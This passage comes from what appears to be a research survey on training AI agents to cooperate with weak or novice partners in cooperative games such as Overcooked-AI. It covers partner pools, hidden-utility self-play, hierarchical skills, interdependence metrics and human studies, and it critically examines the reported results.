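| Playing with | Novice | Medium | Medium, stays close | Medium, keeps distance | Skilled | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
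| A copy of the partner (for people, the medium agent) | 878 | 1,134 | 1,111 | 1,141 | 2,141 | 704 |
| Expert | 694 | 963 | 457 | 711 | 1,826 | 545 |
| Helper for novice | 1,701 | 2,294 | 1,185 | 1,449 | 3,538 | – |
| Helper for medium | 1,587 | 2,434 | 1,227 | 1,548 | 3,792 | 1,547 |
| Helper for "stays close" | 1,254 | 1,836 | 1,932 | 1,405 | 2,733 | – |
| Helper for "keeps distance" | 1,414 | 2,197 | 1,210 | 2,375 | 3,838 | – |
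| Helper for skilled | 1,282 | 2,204 | 1,220 | 1,670 | 3,844 | – |
| Brief helper for medium | 1,337 | 2,148 | 1,193 | 1,550 | 3,009 | 1,083 |

The medium agent scored 1,134 with a copy of itself, 963 with the expert and 2,434 with its own helper. Every artificial partner did worse with the expert than with a copy of itself, and people did worse with the expert than with the medium agent. The expert had practised in a pair where a single network controlled both players. It had probably learned to leave part of the work to a skilled partner, and kept doing so when its partner was less able. A helper gets its reward for whatever works with its actual partner, including that partner's mistakes.

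Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the helper that was trained only briefly still scored 2,148 with the medium agent, 89% more than the medium agent scored with a copy of itself.

People averaged 1,547 with the helper trained for the medium agent, more than twice their score with the medium agent. Only ten people took part, and Tylkin and colleagues don't report how much their scores varied, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The participants also seem to have been fairly weak partners. They scored 545 with the expert, compared with 694 for the novice agent, and they scored about the same as the novice with the helper (1,547 against 1,587). The helper was apparently still useful to players less skilled than the partner it was trained for.

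Differences in skill mattered less than differences in style. Across the novice, medium and skilled partners, the medium agent's helper earned 98% of what three separately matched helpers earned, but with the two partners that had unusual styles, it earned only 64%. Preparing for a partner that was too strong also reduced earnings more than preparing for one that was too weak. The skilled agent's helper earned 25% less with the novice than the novice's own helper did, while the novice's helper earned only 8% less with the skilled agent than the skilled agent's own helper did.

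The partners at all three skill levels came from the same training run, however, so they probably had similar playing styles and differed mainly in skill. Two human novices may differ more in how they play. It is also unclear from the joint scores whether the helpers assisted their partners or took over by shooting most of the invaders.

### Half-trained versions as weak partners

A helper trained for one partner may do poorly with a stranger, so later methods train one agent with a pool of partners. Strouse and colleagues introduced an influential version in 2021 under the name fictitious co-play. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe how it works:

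1. Train several pairs of agents separately by self-play, so that different pairs can settle on different habits.
2. From each pair, keep one player's final policy and two earlier versions of it, saved before it had finished learning.
3. Freeze all these policies and put them in a pool.
4. Train a new agent on the game score, drawing its partner at random from the pool.
5. Let the new agent's choices depend on what has happened so far in the episode, so that it can work out what sort of partner it has.

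Yu and colleagues used a pool of 36 policies. A pool of that size requires twelve self-play runs, and 24 of its policies are versions saved before training finished. The agent therefore spends most of its practice with partners that haven't fully learned the game.

Step 5 matters because the agent does better if it can tell which partner it has. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of partners with $p$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Using the figures from the one-round example, an agent that makes the same choice with every partner averages at most 1.45 jobs a round, while one that recognises each partner averages about 1.52. The real gain is smaller because the agent needs part of the episode to identify its partner.

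Early versions of a policy are a reasonable model of some low-ability partners. They were trained on the same reward as the agent, and they fail because they haven't yet learned some of the steps. But each one comes from a policy that later plays well, so the pool has no partners that learned something wrong and never corrected it. The versions are also frozen, so they can't improve during a game as a newcomer might.

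The pool of training partners can also lack variety. Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play in Distant Tomato, a kitchen where a soup takes three onions or three tomatoes and the tomatoes are further away. All the policies in the pool made only onion soup, so the agent never learned to make any other kind. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to it and made it worthless.

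### Partners with other aims

Hidden-utility self-play, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, adds partners with goals of their own. Each of these partners earns a private reward,

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. A positive weight makes the partner seek the event out, and a negative one makes it avoid the event. The partner learns to maximise this private reward while a second player maximises the real score. Many random weights lead to nearly identical behaviour, so the researchers keep only the partners whose event counts differ most. These fill half the pool, and partners who play for the real score fill the other half.

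Yu and colleagues then tested the trained agents with partners that followed fixed scripts. In Distant Tomato, their agent averaged 278 points with a partner that used only tomatoes, while fictitious co-play averaged 16. Two other scripts are more like a clumsy cook, because they keep leaving onions or dishes on the counters. In Counter Circuit, the new agent scored 108 with the onion script and 79 with the dish script, compared with 64 and 57 for fictitious co-play. The differences were smaller in Coordination Ring, where the new agent was slightly behind the best of the older methods with the onion script.

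Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, each assigned to one of five kitchens. When people tried for high scores, the methods differed little in two simple kitchens. The new agent did better in Counter Circuit and in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, where it averaged 383 points against 317 to 324 for the others. In free play beforehand, people preferred it as the most helpful partner.

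A partner with a hidden reward is good at getting what it wants, so strictly speaking it doesn't have low ability. An agent may not need to distinguish it from an unskilled partner when an unwanted onion is blocking the counter, since the agent has to move the onion either way. But the distinction matters when the agent is deciding whether to bring onions nearer the pot, because this may help a cook who keeps getting lost but won't help one who wants onions on the counters.

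Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of playing, including incompetent play, is a best response under some hidden reward. But a reward that is the same whatever the partner does makes every policy a best response, so it satisfies the theorem without helping to predict how the partner will play. In practice, the method produces only the partners that emerge from training with rewards for weighted events, and these are unlikely to include someone who wants to fill the pot but confuses two keys.

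### Sampling partners who never existed

Even a large pool has gaps between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill some of them with a model that generates new partners. One network reads a recorded episode and compresses a player's behaviour into a short list of numbers, $z$. Another network predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the episode so far. After training on many recordings, the researchers draw a new $z$ for each practice episode, and the second network plays the partner it describes. The agent learns the policy $\pi$ that maximises

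$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\left[V(\pi, \mu_z)\right],$$

where $\mu_z$ is the partner that $z$ produces and $V$ is the team's expected reward.

Liang and colleagues suggest that $z$ can represent a player's style, skill and reaction speed. If the recordings include a hesitant cook and a quick one, a value of $z$ between theirs should produce a cook of middling speed. Fictitious co-play, by contrast, has only the saved versions of its partners. The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. If there are only a few human recordings, the researchers can train the model mainly on simulated play, then adjust it to the human data and sample $z$ around the human average.

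In tests with 80 people on two complicated kitchens, one agent that practised directly with a pool of partners scored 64 in the harder kitchen, while an agent that practised with partners sampled from a model of the same pool scored 88. The version of the sampling method that also used human recordings did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%. In the harder kitchen, the strongest earlier method was the one from 2019 that uses an imitation of human play. It beat all the simulated pools, which suggests that the pools lacked some behaviour found in human play.

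The sampled partners are only as varied as the recordings. One pool contained no policies that used tomatoes, so the model generated none, and agents trained on it did poorly with people. Liang and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". Similarly, the model can blend the failures in its recordings but has little basis for producing a failure that no recorded player showed. Researchers who remove the worst games before training may therefore remove the partners that a helpful agent most needs to practise with. Centring the sampling on the average person also gives the agent less practice with partners like the weakest people.

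| Practice partners | Low ability they represent | What they tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | None that lasts, since the copies improve with the agent | Any partner who stays weak |
| Half-trained versions | Steps not yet learned, and erratic play | Settled misunderstandings, and learning during the game |
| Partners with hidden rewards | Unproductive behaviour, such as scattering onions | Trying to do a job and failing |
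| Sampled partners | Blends of weaknesses in the recordings | Weaknesses nobody recorded |

### Switching between several ways of playing

An agent trained with a varied pool of partners can still settle on one way of playing that works tolerably well with all of them. Hierarchical training is meant to prevent this by splitting the agent into two levels. A manager picks one of a few "skills" based on the state of the game, and a controller chooses the moves for that skill until the agent ends it and the manager picks again. With a weak partner, one skill might be to fetch onions and another to serve.

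The game score alone doesn't keep the skills distinct, and they often all turn into the same behaviour. Two 2026 papers by the same researchers add different rewards to stop this. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a method called PASD. It rewards the agent when a skill leads to similar situations with different partners, and to situations unlike those that other skills produce. The second method, IAD, comes from Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. Its extra reward is

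$$r_{\text{IAD}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $z$ is now the current skill. The KL divergence measures how far the odds of each move under this skill differ from the odds averaged over all skills. It is zero when the skill makes no difference.

Under both methods, agents trained with 16 simulated partners at various stages of training and were tested with 16 new ones. The table compares the two methods with fictitious co-play and with HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method. The last column gives each new method's gain over the better baseline.

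| Layout | Fictitious co-play | HiPT | PASD | IAD | Gain (PASD / IAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 | 117.9 | 165.8 | 173.0 | 20% / 26% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 | 86.2 | 145.8 | 140.6 | 61% / 55% |
| Coordination Ring | 83.9 | 96.0 | 101.3 | 115.4 | 6% / 20% |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 12% / 18% |
| Forced Coordination | 36.7 | 35.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 28% / 21% |

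The gains are largest in Asymmetric Advantages, as one might expect, since dividing the jobs well matters most there. In Forced Coordination, the gain is about half a soup per episode, and PASD's scores there varied by more than that between early, middle and late versions of the partners.

Fictitious co-play may also have been undertrained in this comparison. Ahmad and colleagues trained every method for 10 million timesteps, whereas Yu and colleagues used 100 million. Paired with an imitation of human play in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, fictitious co-play scored 80 and PASD scored 112.5 after the shorter training. Yu and colleagues got at least 204 from fictitious co-play in the same kitchen. The comparison is rough because the imitations weren't identical, but much longer training may raise scores more than adding a second level of control.

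Both papers also report tests with people, but these results need particular caution. In the PASD study, 19 people averaged between 20 and 136 points with HiPT, depending on the kitchen, and between 35 and 198 with PASD. These averages imply gains of 30% to 75%, but the paper reports 22% to 47%. The IAD study had 24 participants and a different method, yet Ahmad and colleagues report the same averages in all five kitchens, apart from rounding. The two sets of results therefore can't count as independent evidence that hierarchical training helps people.

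PASD's training rewards also encourage the agent to take over. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the agent loses 20 points in training whenever its partner delivers a soup, which cancels the 20 points the team earns from the delivery. The penalty may discourage the freeloading that Carroll and colleagues saw, in which agents let a competent partner do the work. But it could also teach the wrong division of labour. In the earlier example of a partner who was slow at everything, the team did best when she served the soup and the agent handled the onions, but an agent trained with this penalty would have reason to serve the soup itself.

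### Preparing for a partner who does worse than expected

Risk-averse training makes the agent prefer policies that still do reasonably well if its partner lets it down. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine risk aversion with the assumption that players choose noisily. In one version, the agent values an uncertain reward $u$ at

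$$-\frac{1}{\tau} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\tau u}\right],$$

where the average is over what the partner might do. Here $\tau$ measures aversion to risk. When it is close to zero, this value is the ordinary average, and when it is very large, only the worst case counts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting for the partner to fill the pot yields two soups if she succeeds and none if she fails. She succeeds half the time, so waiting yields one soup on average, while cooking alone always yields 0.8. A risk-neutral agent therefore waits. At $\tau = 1$, the agent values waiting at only 0.57, so it cooks alone, as it does whenever $\tau$ is above about 0.41.

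This is equivalent to planning for a partner who does worse than the agent estimates, with a penalty that rules out wildly pessimistic assumptions. If she actually succeeds half the time, caution yields 0.2 fewer soups per attempt than waiting. If she succeeds only 30% of the time, waiting yields 0.6 soups per attempt and caution yields 0.2 more. Whether the agent should be cautious therefore depends on how much it can trust its estimate of her ability.

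Assuming that choices are noisy also makes an agent less sensitive to small errors in its reward estimates. Suppose two cooks must go around a ring in the same direction, and clockwise is worth 1 and anticlockwise 0.99. If an agent always chooses the direction with the higher estimated value, a tiny error in the estimates can make it switch direction. Gonzales and colleagues prove that, with their method, a small change in the estimated rewards produces only a small change in the policy. An agent that can still go either way should be easier for an unfamiliar partner to work with.

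They report that their agents did about as well as existing methods with the partners they had trained with. With partners from other training runs, their agents were much more robust than agents trained to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. This test mainly measures how well agents handle unfamiliar partners. A fully trained partner from another run may have different habits but no particular weakness, so the result only indirectly supports using the method with a partner who fails often.

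### Whether half-trained agents fail as people do

In Space Invaders, a helper that had practiced with a partly trained agent more than doubled people's scores, which is the best sign that artificial novices can stand in for human ones. But that game simply adds the players' points together. In a kitchen, one cook can ruin the other's soup by adding an onion, so the helper may need to predict its partner's next action more accurately.

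Other results suggest that the kind of failure matters. In the lunar-landing experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the pilot that never used its main engine did far better with an agent that had practised with it than with agents that hadn't. Yu and colleagues found that real people also vary more than imitation models trained on human games, which covered only a narrow part of the behaviour that people showed.

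Two partners can have the same average success rate and need different responses. Suppose a partly trained agent has a 50% chance of getting an onion into the pot on each try, independently of earlier tries. Its chance of getting at least one in after three tries is 87.5%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a newcomer has misunderstood the controls. She always fails if she has and always succeeds if she hasn't, so her chance of getting at least one in after three tries is still 50%. After two failures, the partly trained agent has a 50% chance on its next try, while the newcomer is certain to fail again. An agent that has practised only with the first kind of partner will keep waiting for the newcomer to succeed.

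People also learn as they play. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn to anticipate an agent's habits within a single episode, which frozen practice partners can't do. The newcomer might work out the controls after her second failure. Training with partners who adapt is harder because the agent's help affects how much they learn.

Researchers could settle the question by recording human novices and half-trained agents that earn similar scores, then comparing which tasks they fail at and how often they repeat a mistake. They could then train one helper on each group and test both helpers with new human novices. If the two helpers did equally well, half-trained agents would be a cheap and adequate substitute for people. If the helper trained on human novices did better, recordings of poor players would be worth collecting and keeping.

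## What cooking-game tests measure and miss

Researchers usually compare training methods by average reward, which in Overcooked-AI is the average number of points a team earns per episode. The agent's partner may be a held-out policy (a simulated player it never trained with), a cloned human model (a network that imitates recorded human play) or a person. Newer studies often score teams the same way. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), for example, teams play in the five kitchens from 2019 and try to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out.

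### What an average can hide

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cook working alone makes a soup every 50 timesteps, while two cooks who share the work well make 13 soups in a 400-timestep episode. If the agent does all the work while its partner stands idle, the team serves eight soups and scores 160, at 20 points per soup. The team gets the same score if the person does all the work while the agent stands idle. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) warn about this second case in *Who is Helping Whom?*, because a person who makes up for a poor agent also hides how poor it is.

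The table compares three agents, each tested with a skilled partner and with one who never moves. It assumes that the skilled partner steps aside when the agent insists on doing everything.

| Agent | With a skilled partner | With an idle partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooks alone | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Always leaves half the work to its partner | 260 | 0 | 130 |
| Works out which partner it has | 260 | 160 | 210 |

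Although the lone cook makes no use of good partners, it has a higher average than the agent that always shares. If fewer than about 38% of the test partners were idle, the sharing agent would have the higher average. The ranking of these two agents therefore depends on which partners the researchers chose.

### Counting how often players enable each other

Biswas and colleagues propose measuring interdependence as well as reward. They describe each action in STRIPS, a notation from automated planning that lists the facts an action requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Two actions by different players are interdependent when the first makes true something that the second requires:

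$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Here player $j$ acts at time $t$ and player $i$ acts $k$ timesteps later. For example, if a person puts an onion on the counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, and this must be true before the agent can pick the onion up.

An interdependence is constructive if the object exchanged contributes to the goal and the exchange doesn't loop. An onion contributes if it ends up in a soup that the team serves. An exchange loops if the giver gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver has already held it in that state, so passing a dish back and forth isn't constructive.

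*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), a longer version of the study, explains how a program counts these exchanges in a recorded game:

1. It lists the objects that the team delivered.
2. It goes through the game one timestep at a time and keeps a list of each player's effects that still hold.
3. For every action, it checks whether a precondition matches an effect on the other player's list.
4. It applies the tests to each match and counts it as constructive or as one of several unproductive kinds.

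The researchers also record offers, such as an onion left on the counter, and how many the agent fails to take up. But the measure covers only interdependence that involves an object, so an agent gets no credit for stepping aside to let its partner pass.

### Four agents, two kitchens and 36 people

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods. Two were fictitious co-play (FCP) and hidden-utility self-play (HSP), described in the previous section. The other two, MEP and COLE, also use a pool of simulated partners. MEP rewards variety among the partners, and COLE accounts for how badly different players cooperate.

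The tests used Counter Circuit, where one cook can make a whole soup, and Forced Coordination, where the cooks must work together to make one. The researchers recruited 36 university students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Twenty-three of the 36 had no experience with Overcooked. Participants played a practice round and then 16 rounds, each with a different trained partner.

One version of the study describes the task as making three soups within a time limit, and the other as making a single soup within 60 seconds. Neither description fits the results, because the best human-agent teams scored 120 points, or six soups.

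The table gives average results with people. The "ignored" columns show the share of people's offers that the agent didn't take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
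| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the teams averaged less than one constructive interdependence per soup, though a team that passed every onion across the counter would have at least three. Score and interdependence were weakly correlated there (r = 0.19), compared with r = 0.81 in Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a fair measure of cooperation only when the task requires it.

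The stronger correlation is less informative than it looks, because in Forced Coordination the new measure was almost certain to rise with the score. Every soup there needs four objects passed across the counter, and the table shows almost exactly four constructive interdependencies per soup. COLE's teams, for instance, averaged 2.84 soups and 11.37 constructive interdependencies.

The Counter Circuit results better support measuring interdependence separately from reward. When each agent played with a copy of itself, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's only 1.82, a difference that the reward doesn't capture.

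### When working alone is the right answer

Low interdependence may sometimes be the right choice for these agents. In the one-round example, the agent should take over from a very weak partner, and then has little reason to pass them anything. Most of the participants were also new to the game. If a newcomer puts an onion down beside the pot by mistake, that counts as an offer under this measure, but the agent may do better to fetch its own onion than to walk over and collect that one.

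Other results from the study also give the reply some support. With a cloned human model in Counter Circuit, HSP scored 160 with 4.5 constructive interdependencies, while COLE scored 100 with 7.5. More cooperation went with fewer soups. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward,

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{teaming}},$$

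and trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million timesteps. Interdependence rose steadily and the task reward stayed about the same. Biswas and colleagues take this as good news, since cooperation cost nothing. But it apparently earned nothing either, so a team that cares only about soup had no reason to want more of it.

The reply doesn't hold for the study's scripted partner, which reliably put onions on the counter for the agent to collect. COLE scored 36 points with this partner and MEP scored 43, or about two soups each. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, whereas a pair in which both players followed the plan would have had 4.4. HSP and FCP took none of these onions and served no soup, although either could have cooked alone in this kitchen.

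That failure may be specific to the agents or the script, because both methods scored points in the same kitchen when Yu and colleagues tested them with a scripted partner that kept leaving onions on the counters.

To separate a justified takeover from a failure to cooperate, researchers need to know what the best available agent would have earned with the same partner. The shortfall is called regret:

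$$\text{regret}(\pi_a, \pi_p) = \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \pi_p) - u(\pi_a, \pi_p),$$

where $u$ is the team's expected reward, as before. In the invented example, the agent that always cooks alone has no regret with the idle partner and a regret of 100 with the skilled one. The agent that always shares has none with the skilled partner and 160 with the idle one. For a simulated partner, researchers can estimate the maximum by training an agent directly with that partner. They can't do this with a person, who won't play millions of episodes.

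A simpler check is to keep the agent the same and change the partner. An agent that takes over because its partner is weak should hand work back when the partner is strong. With a very weak partner, an agent that always takes over scores the same as one that takes over only when it should, so telling them apart requires a stronger partner.

The order of events also helps show whether an agent is responding to its partner's failures. It may be if it starts filling the pot after its partner has failed several times, but not if it does so from the first timestep. Biswas and colleagues don't report how skilled each participant was or when the agents began working alone, so their results with people don't show how much of the low interdependence was justified.

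### Melting Pot's skilled and idle partners

Some of these comparisons already exist in Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests from DeepMind. Researchers may train agents in its environments for as long as they like, then test them there with unfamiliar partners. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had a kitchen where an agent joined three cooks who each tried to do every job. The agent was supposed to notice that they weren't helping and work independently too. In another kitchen, it joined three cooks who coordinated, and had to help where it could without getting in their way.

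*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with seven kitchens, including all five from 2019. Three of the original layouts come with three kinds of partner. The table shows how Agapiou and colleagues think an agent should respond to each kind of partner in Cramped Room, the smallest of the three layouts.

| Partner | What the partner does | What the agent should do |
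|---|---|---|
| Skilled chef | Concentrates on putting tomatoes in the pot | Plate and deliver the soup, and otherwise keep clear |
| Semi-skilled apprentice | Plays like the skilled chef at an earlier point in training | Plate and deliver, and occasionally add tomatoes |
| Unhelpful partner | Never moves | Do everything, using the supplies the partner isn't blocking |

These are close to dividing the work, assisting or partly taking over, and taking over completely. An agent that always responds the same way should do badly in at least one of them. The unhelpful partner is an extreme case, because a low-ability partner at least tries. Forced Coordination has no unhelpful partner, which makes sense because the agent couldn't serve any soup with one.

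The published scores are weak evidence about this skill, because the agents never learned to cook. Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard kinds of agent for a billion steps each, but at cooking they scored close to an agent that acted at random. Most earlier work gives agents a small bonus in training for putting ingredients in the pot. Agapiou and colleagues left it out to treat all their environments alike, and they say this is why the scores look so low.

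The skilled chef's team scored higher with the random agent than with any trained agent, because the random agent mostly stayed out of the chef's way while the trained agents interfered. A team's score can therefore be highest when the agent contributes nothing.

High scores with the unhelpful partner can be misleading for a different reason. Melting Pot rescales scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best is supposed to be an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test. But in four of the kitchens, the exploiter did no better than the random agent when paired with the unhelpful partner, so an agent could score near 1 there while making almost no soup.

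*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) got more informative results in Asymmetric Advantages. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did moderately well with the skilled partner but very badly with the unhelpful one, apparently because self-play had accustomed it to a partner who did the other half of the work. Simple language-model agents, by contrast, did fairly well when they could just repeat the steps of the recipe, and worse when they had to fit in with a partner who was working. The study's own agent, which uses a language model to form and check guesses about its partner, scored highest with every partner. The comparison isn't quite even, because the language-model agents were given the rules of the game and the reinforcement-learning agent had to learn them.

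An overall average would have hidden these opposite weaknesses. *Beyond the high score* (2025) addresses this problem in a contest based on Melting Pot, which ranked entries by the average reward of the players under test. The paper labels each scenario with its cooperative demands, then profiles each entry's abilities from its pattern of scores. Such a profile could list working with a good partner and working around a useless one as separate abilities.

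### Cloned players, short games and silent partners

Tests with cloned human models are easy to run, but they can rank agents wrongly. In the Counter Circuit tests by Biswas and colleagues, HSP scored highest with the cloned model (160) but only third with people (41). COLE scored 100 with the clone, well behind HSP and MEP, but came first with people (76). The two sets of scores may come from rounds of different lengths, so their levels aren't comparable, but if the clone were a good substitute for people, the same agent should at least come first with both.

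Changing the kitchen can prevent a player from earning a high score alone. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked with several recipes, in which the two players have to coordinate to make a dish. This also prevents an agent from fully taking over from a weak partner, so a test of compensation needs both kitchens that require coordination and kitchens that allow solo play.

Short episodes favour agents that decide quickly over those that first learn about their partner. As the earlier example of a test round showed, an episode may end before what the agent learns can make up for the time spent learning it. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study changed partners every round, so no pair had long to adjust.

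The lack of a chat channel adds to the difficulty. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a person and a language-model agent cook together and can exchange messages. The researchers can separately switch off the agent's ability to send messages and its use of the person's messages to infer what the person is planning. The same switches would let researchers measure how much worse an agent compensates for a weak partner when it can't ask questions. However, the agent updates its beliefs about the person only every 75 timesteps, which would be five times in a standard episode.

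### How people rate the agents

People may not notice that an agent is ignoring them. After each round, Biswas and colleagues asked participants to rate statements about their partner from 1 to 5. In Counter Circuit, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33, and "My partner attempted to work with me" 3.31. Both averages were significantly above the neutral 3 (p-values < 0.01), although the agents had left at least 70% of people's offers unused. Participants rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination (p = 0.035). None of the statements covered whether the agent had done the participant's job, or whether the participant minded.

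The closest evidence on that question comes from a different game. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with AI agents. Two players collect coins of two colours, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Some agents considered only their own reward, and others also considered their partner's. Half of each kind were clumsy because they acted at random half the time.

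In the first two studies, people preferred agents that seemed warm, and these impressions predicted their preferences better than game scores did. They liked agents slightly less when the agents seemed more competent. In the third study, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. A one-point rise in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent (odds ratio 2.10), while perceived competence made no clear difference (p = 0.88).

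Coins is a poor model of how people react to a skilled agent that takes over, because a competent selfish agent in Coins takes points from the person, whereas an agent that fills the pot earns points for both. But the choice between playing together and playing alone would work well in a cooking game. If a person would rather cook alone for fewer points, the agent's way of helping has a drawback that the score doesn't include.

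### What a better test would vary and record

Some recent tests, including one by Ahmad and colleagues, vary the partner's skill by using versions of it saved at different stages of training. However, the less-trained versions tend to be worse at everything, while many real partners are good at one job and poor at another. A test of whether an agent compensates for its partner would control several factors separately.

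| What to vary | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The partner's success rate at each job | Where the agent switches between dividing, assisting and taking over |
| Random slips or a repeated misunderstanding | Whether the agent keeps waiting for a success that won't come |
| Low ability or an unusual but workable plan | Whether the agent takes over from a partner who doesn't need it |
| Whether one cook can make a whole soup | Whether the agent can assist when it can't take over |
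| The partner's ability halfway through | Whether the agent hands a job back once the partner can do it |
| Whether the players can talk | How much of the difficulty comes from silence |

The researchers would record the score with each partner separately, the agent's score alone, and an estimate of the best possible score with each partner. They would also log who did each step, which offers each side accepted, and when the agent started or stopped doing its partner's job. With human partners, they could add a few rounds without help before and after the test to measure each person's ability directly, then let each person choose whether to continue alone.

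## How help changes the partner over time

In the examples so far, the partner's chance of doing her part unaided, $p$, stays the same whatever the agent does, but real partners change. A newcomer may learn the way to the pot if the agent helps her with the onions, but she may not if she stands by while the agent fills it. If help can change $p$, the agent has to compare its options over a whole session instead of a single round.

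### Assisting now for a better partner later

Suppose $p$ is 0.15. With the figures from the one-round example, taking over yields 1.30 jobs per round and assisting yields 1.275, so the agent should take over if there is only one round. Now suppose that each assisted round raises $p$ by 0.05, and that the partner learns nothing when the agent takes over.

| Round | $p$ at the start, if assisted so far | Jobs from assisting | Total from assisting | Total from taking over |
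|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.275 | 1.275 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.300 | 2.575 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.325 | 3.900 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.350 | 5.250 | 5.20 |

Assisting catches up after three rounds and leads from the fourth. If each assisted round raises $p$ by $\delta$ instead, assisting catches up after $1 + 0.1/\delta$ rounds. With a partner who gains only 0.01 per round, this takes eleven rounds, most of an Overcooked episode of about thirteen soups.

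With many rounds left, the agent should also keep assisting after $p$ passes 0.6, the point where dividing becomes better for a single round. At $p = 0.8$, assisting yields 0.1 fewer jobs than dividing but adds 0.05 jobs to every later round in which she works alone, so assisting is better overall if more than two such rounds remain. Over 20 rounds, taking over throughout yields 26.0 jobs. Assisting until $p$ reaches 0.6 and then dividing yields 28.9. The best schedule, assisting for 16 rounds and dividing for the last four, yields 30.8. This assumes that she learns only with help. If she learns just as fast alone, the agent should switch at 0.6 as before.

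Now suppose that each takeover lowers $p$ by 0.03 because she gets out of practice. Taking over still yields 1.30 jobs, since that figure doesn't depend on her, and the loss appears only when she has to do the job again. After five takeovers, her $p$ has dropped from 0.15 to 0, and assisting would then need nine rounds instead of three to match taking over.

In a session of 12 rounds, assisting throughout yields 16.95 jobs and taking over throughout yields 15.6. But if the agent takes over for the first five rounds, it should keep doing so, because assisting would yield fewer jobs than taking over in the remaining seven. An agent that replans every round wouldn't notice its earlier mistake, because taking over is now the best choice given its partner's current ability. If the agent were called away at that point, the partner would fail every time, whereas after five assisted rounds she would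 succeed 40% of the time.

These rates are invented, and help may even lower $p$, as it may have for the helped players in the radar game that Barnes and colleagues used. If it does, assisting this partner would never catch up with taking over.

### A partner who is still learning which option pays

A partner may also do badly because she hasn't yet found out which option works. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, like someone facing a row of slot machines. In their version, each round has three steps:

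1. The partner requests an option, based on which options the agent has chosen so far and what they paid.
2. The agent sees her request but never sees any payoffs. It either carries out the request or substitutes another option.
3. She sees which option the agent chose and what it paid.

Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible result, here added up over $T$ rounds:

$$\bar R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

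where $\mu^*$ is the best option's average payoff and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the option the agent chose in round $t$.

If the partner already knew the best option and only occasionally requested another, the agent could follow her most frequent request, and its expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long they played. If she is still learning which option is best, this rule can fail permanently. Suppose one option gives a known reward, and the other is better on average but gives poor rewards the first few times. She goes back to requesting the known option, the agent carries out her request, and neither of them tries the better option again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when a learner always requests the option with the best record so far.

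The agent can avoid the trap by doing the exploring that its partner would have skipped. It tries every option itself from time to time, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise chooses the option she requests most often. The team's average regret per round then falls to zero, as long as she requests the option with the best record more often than any other.

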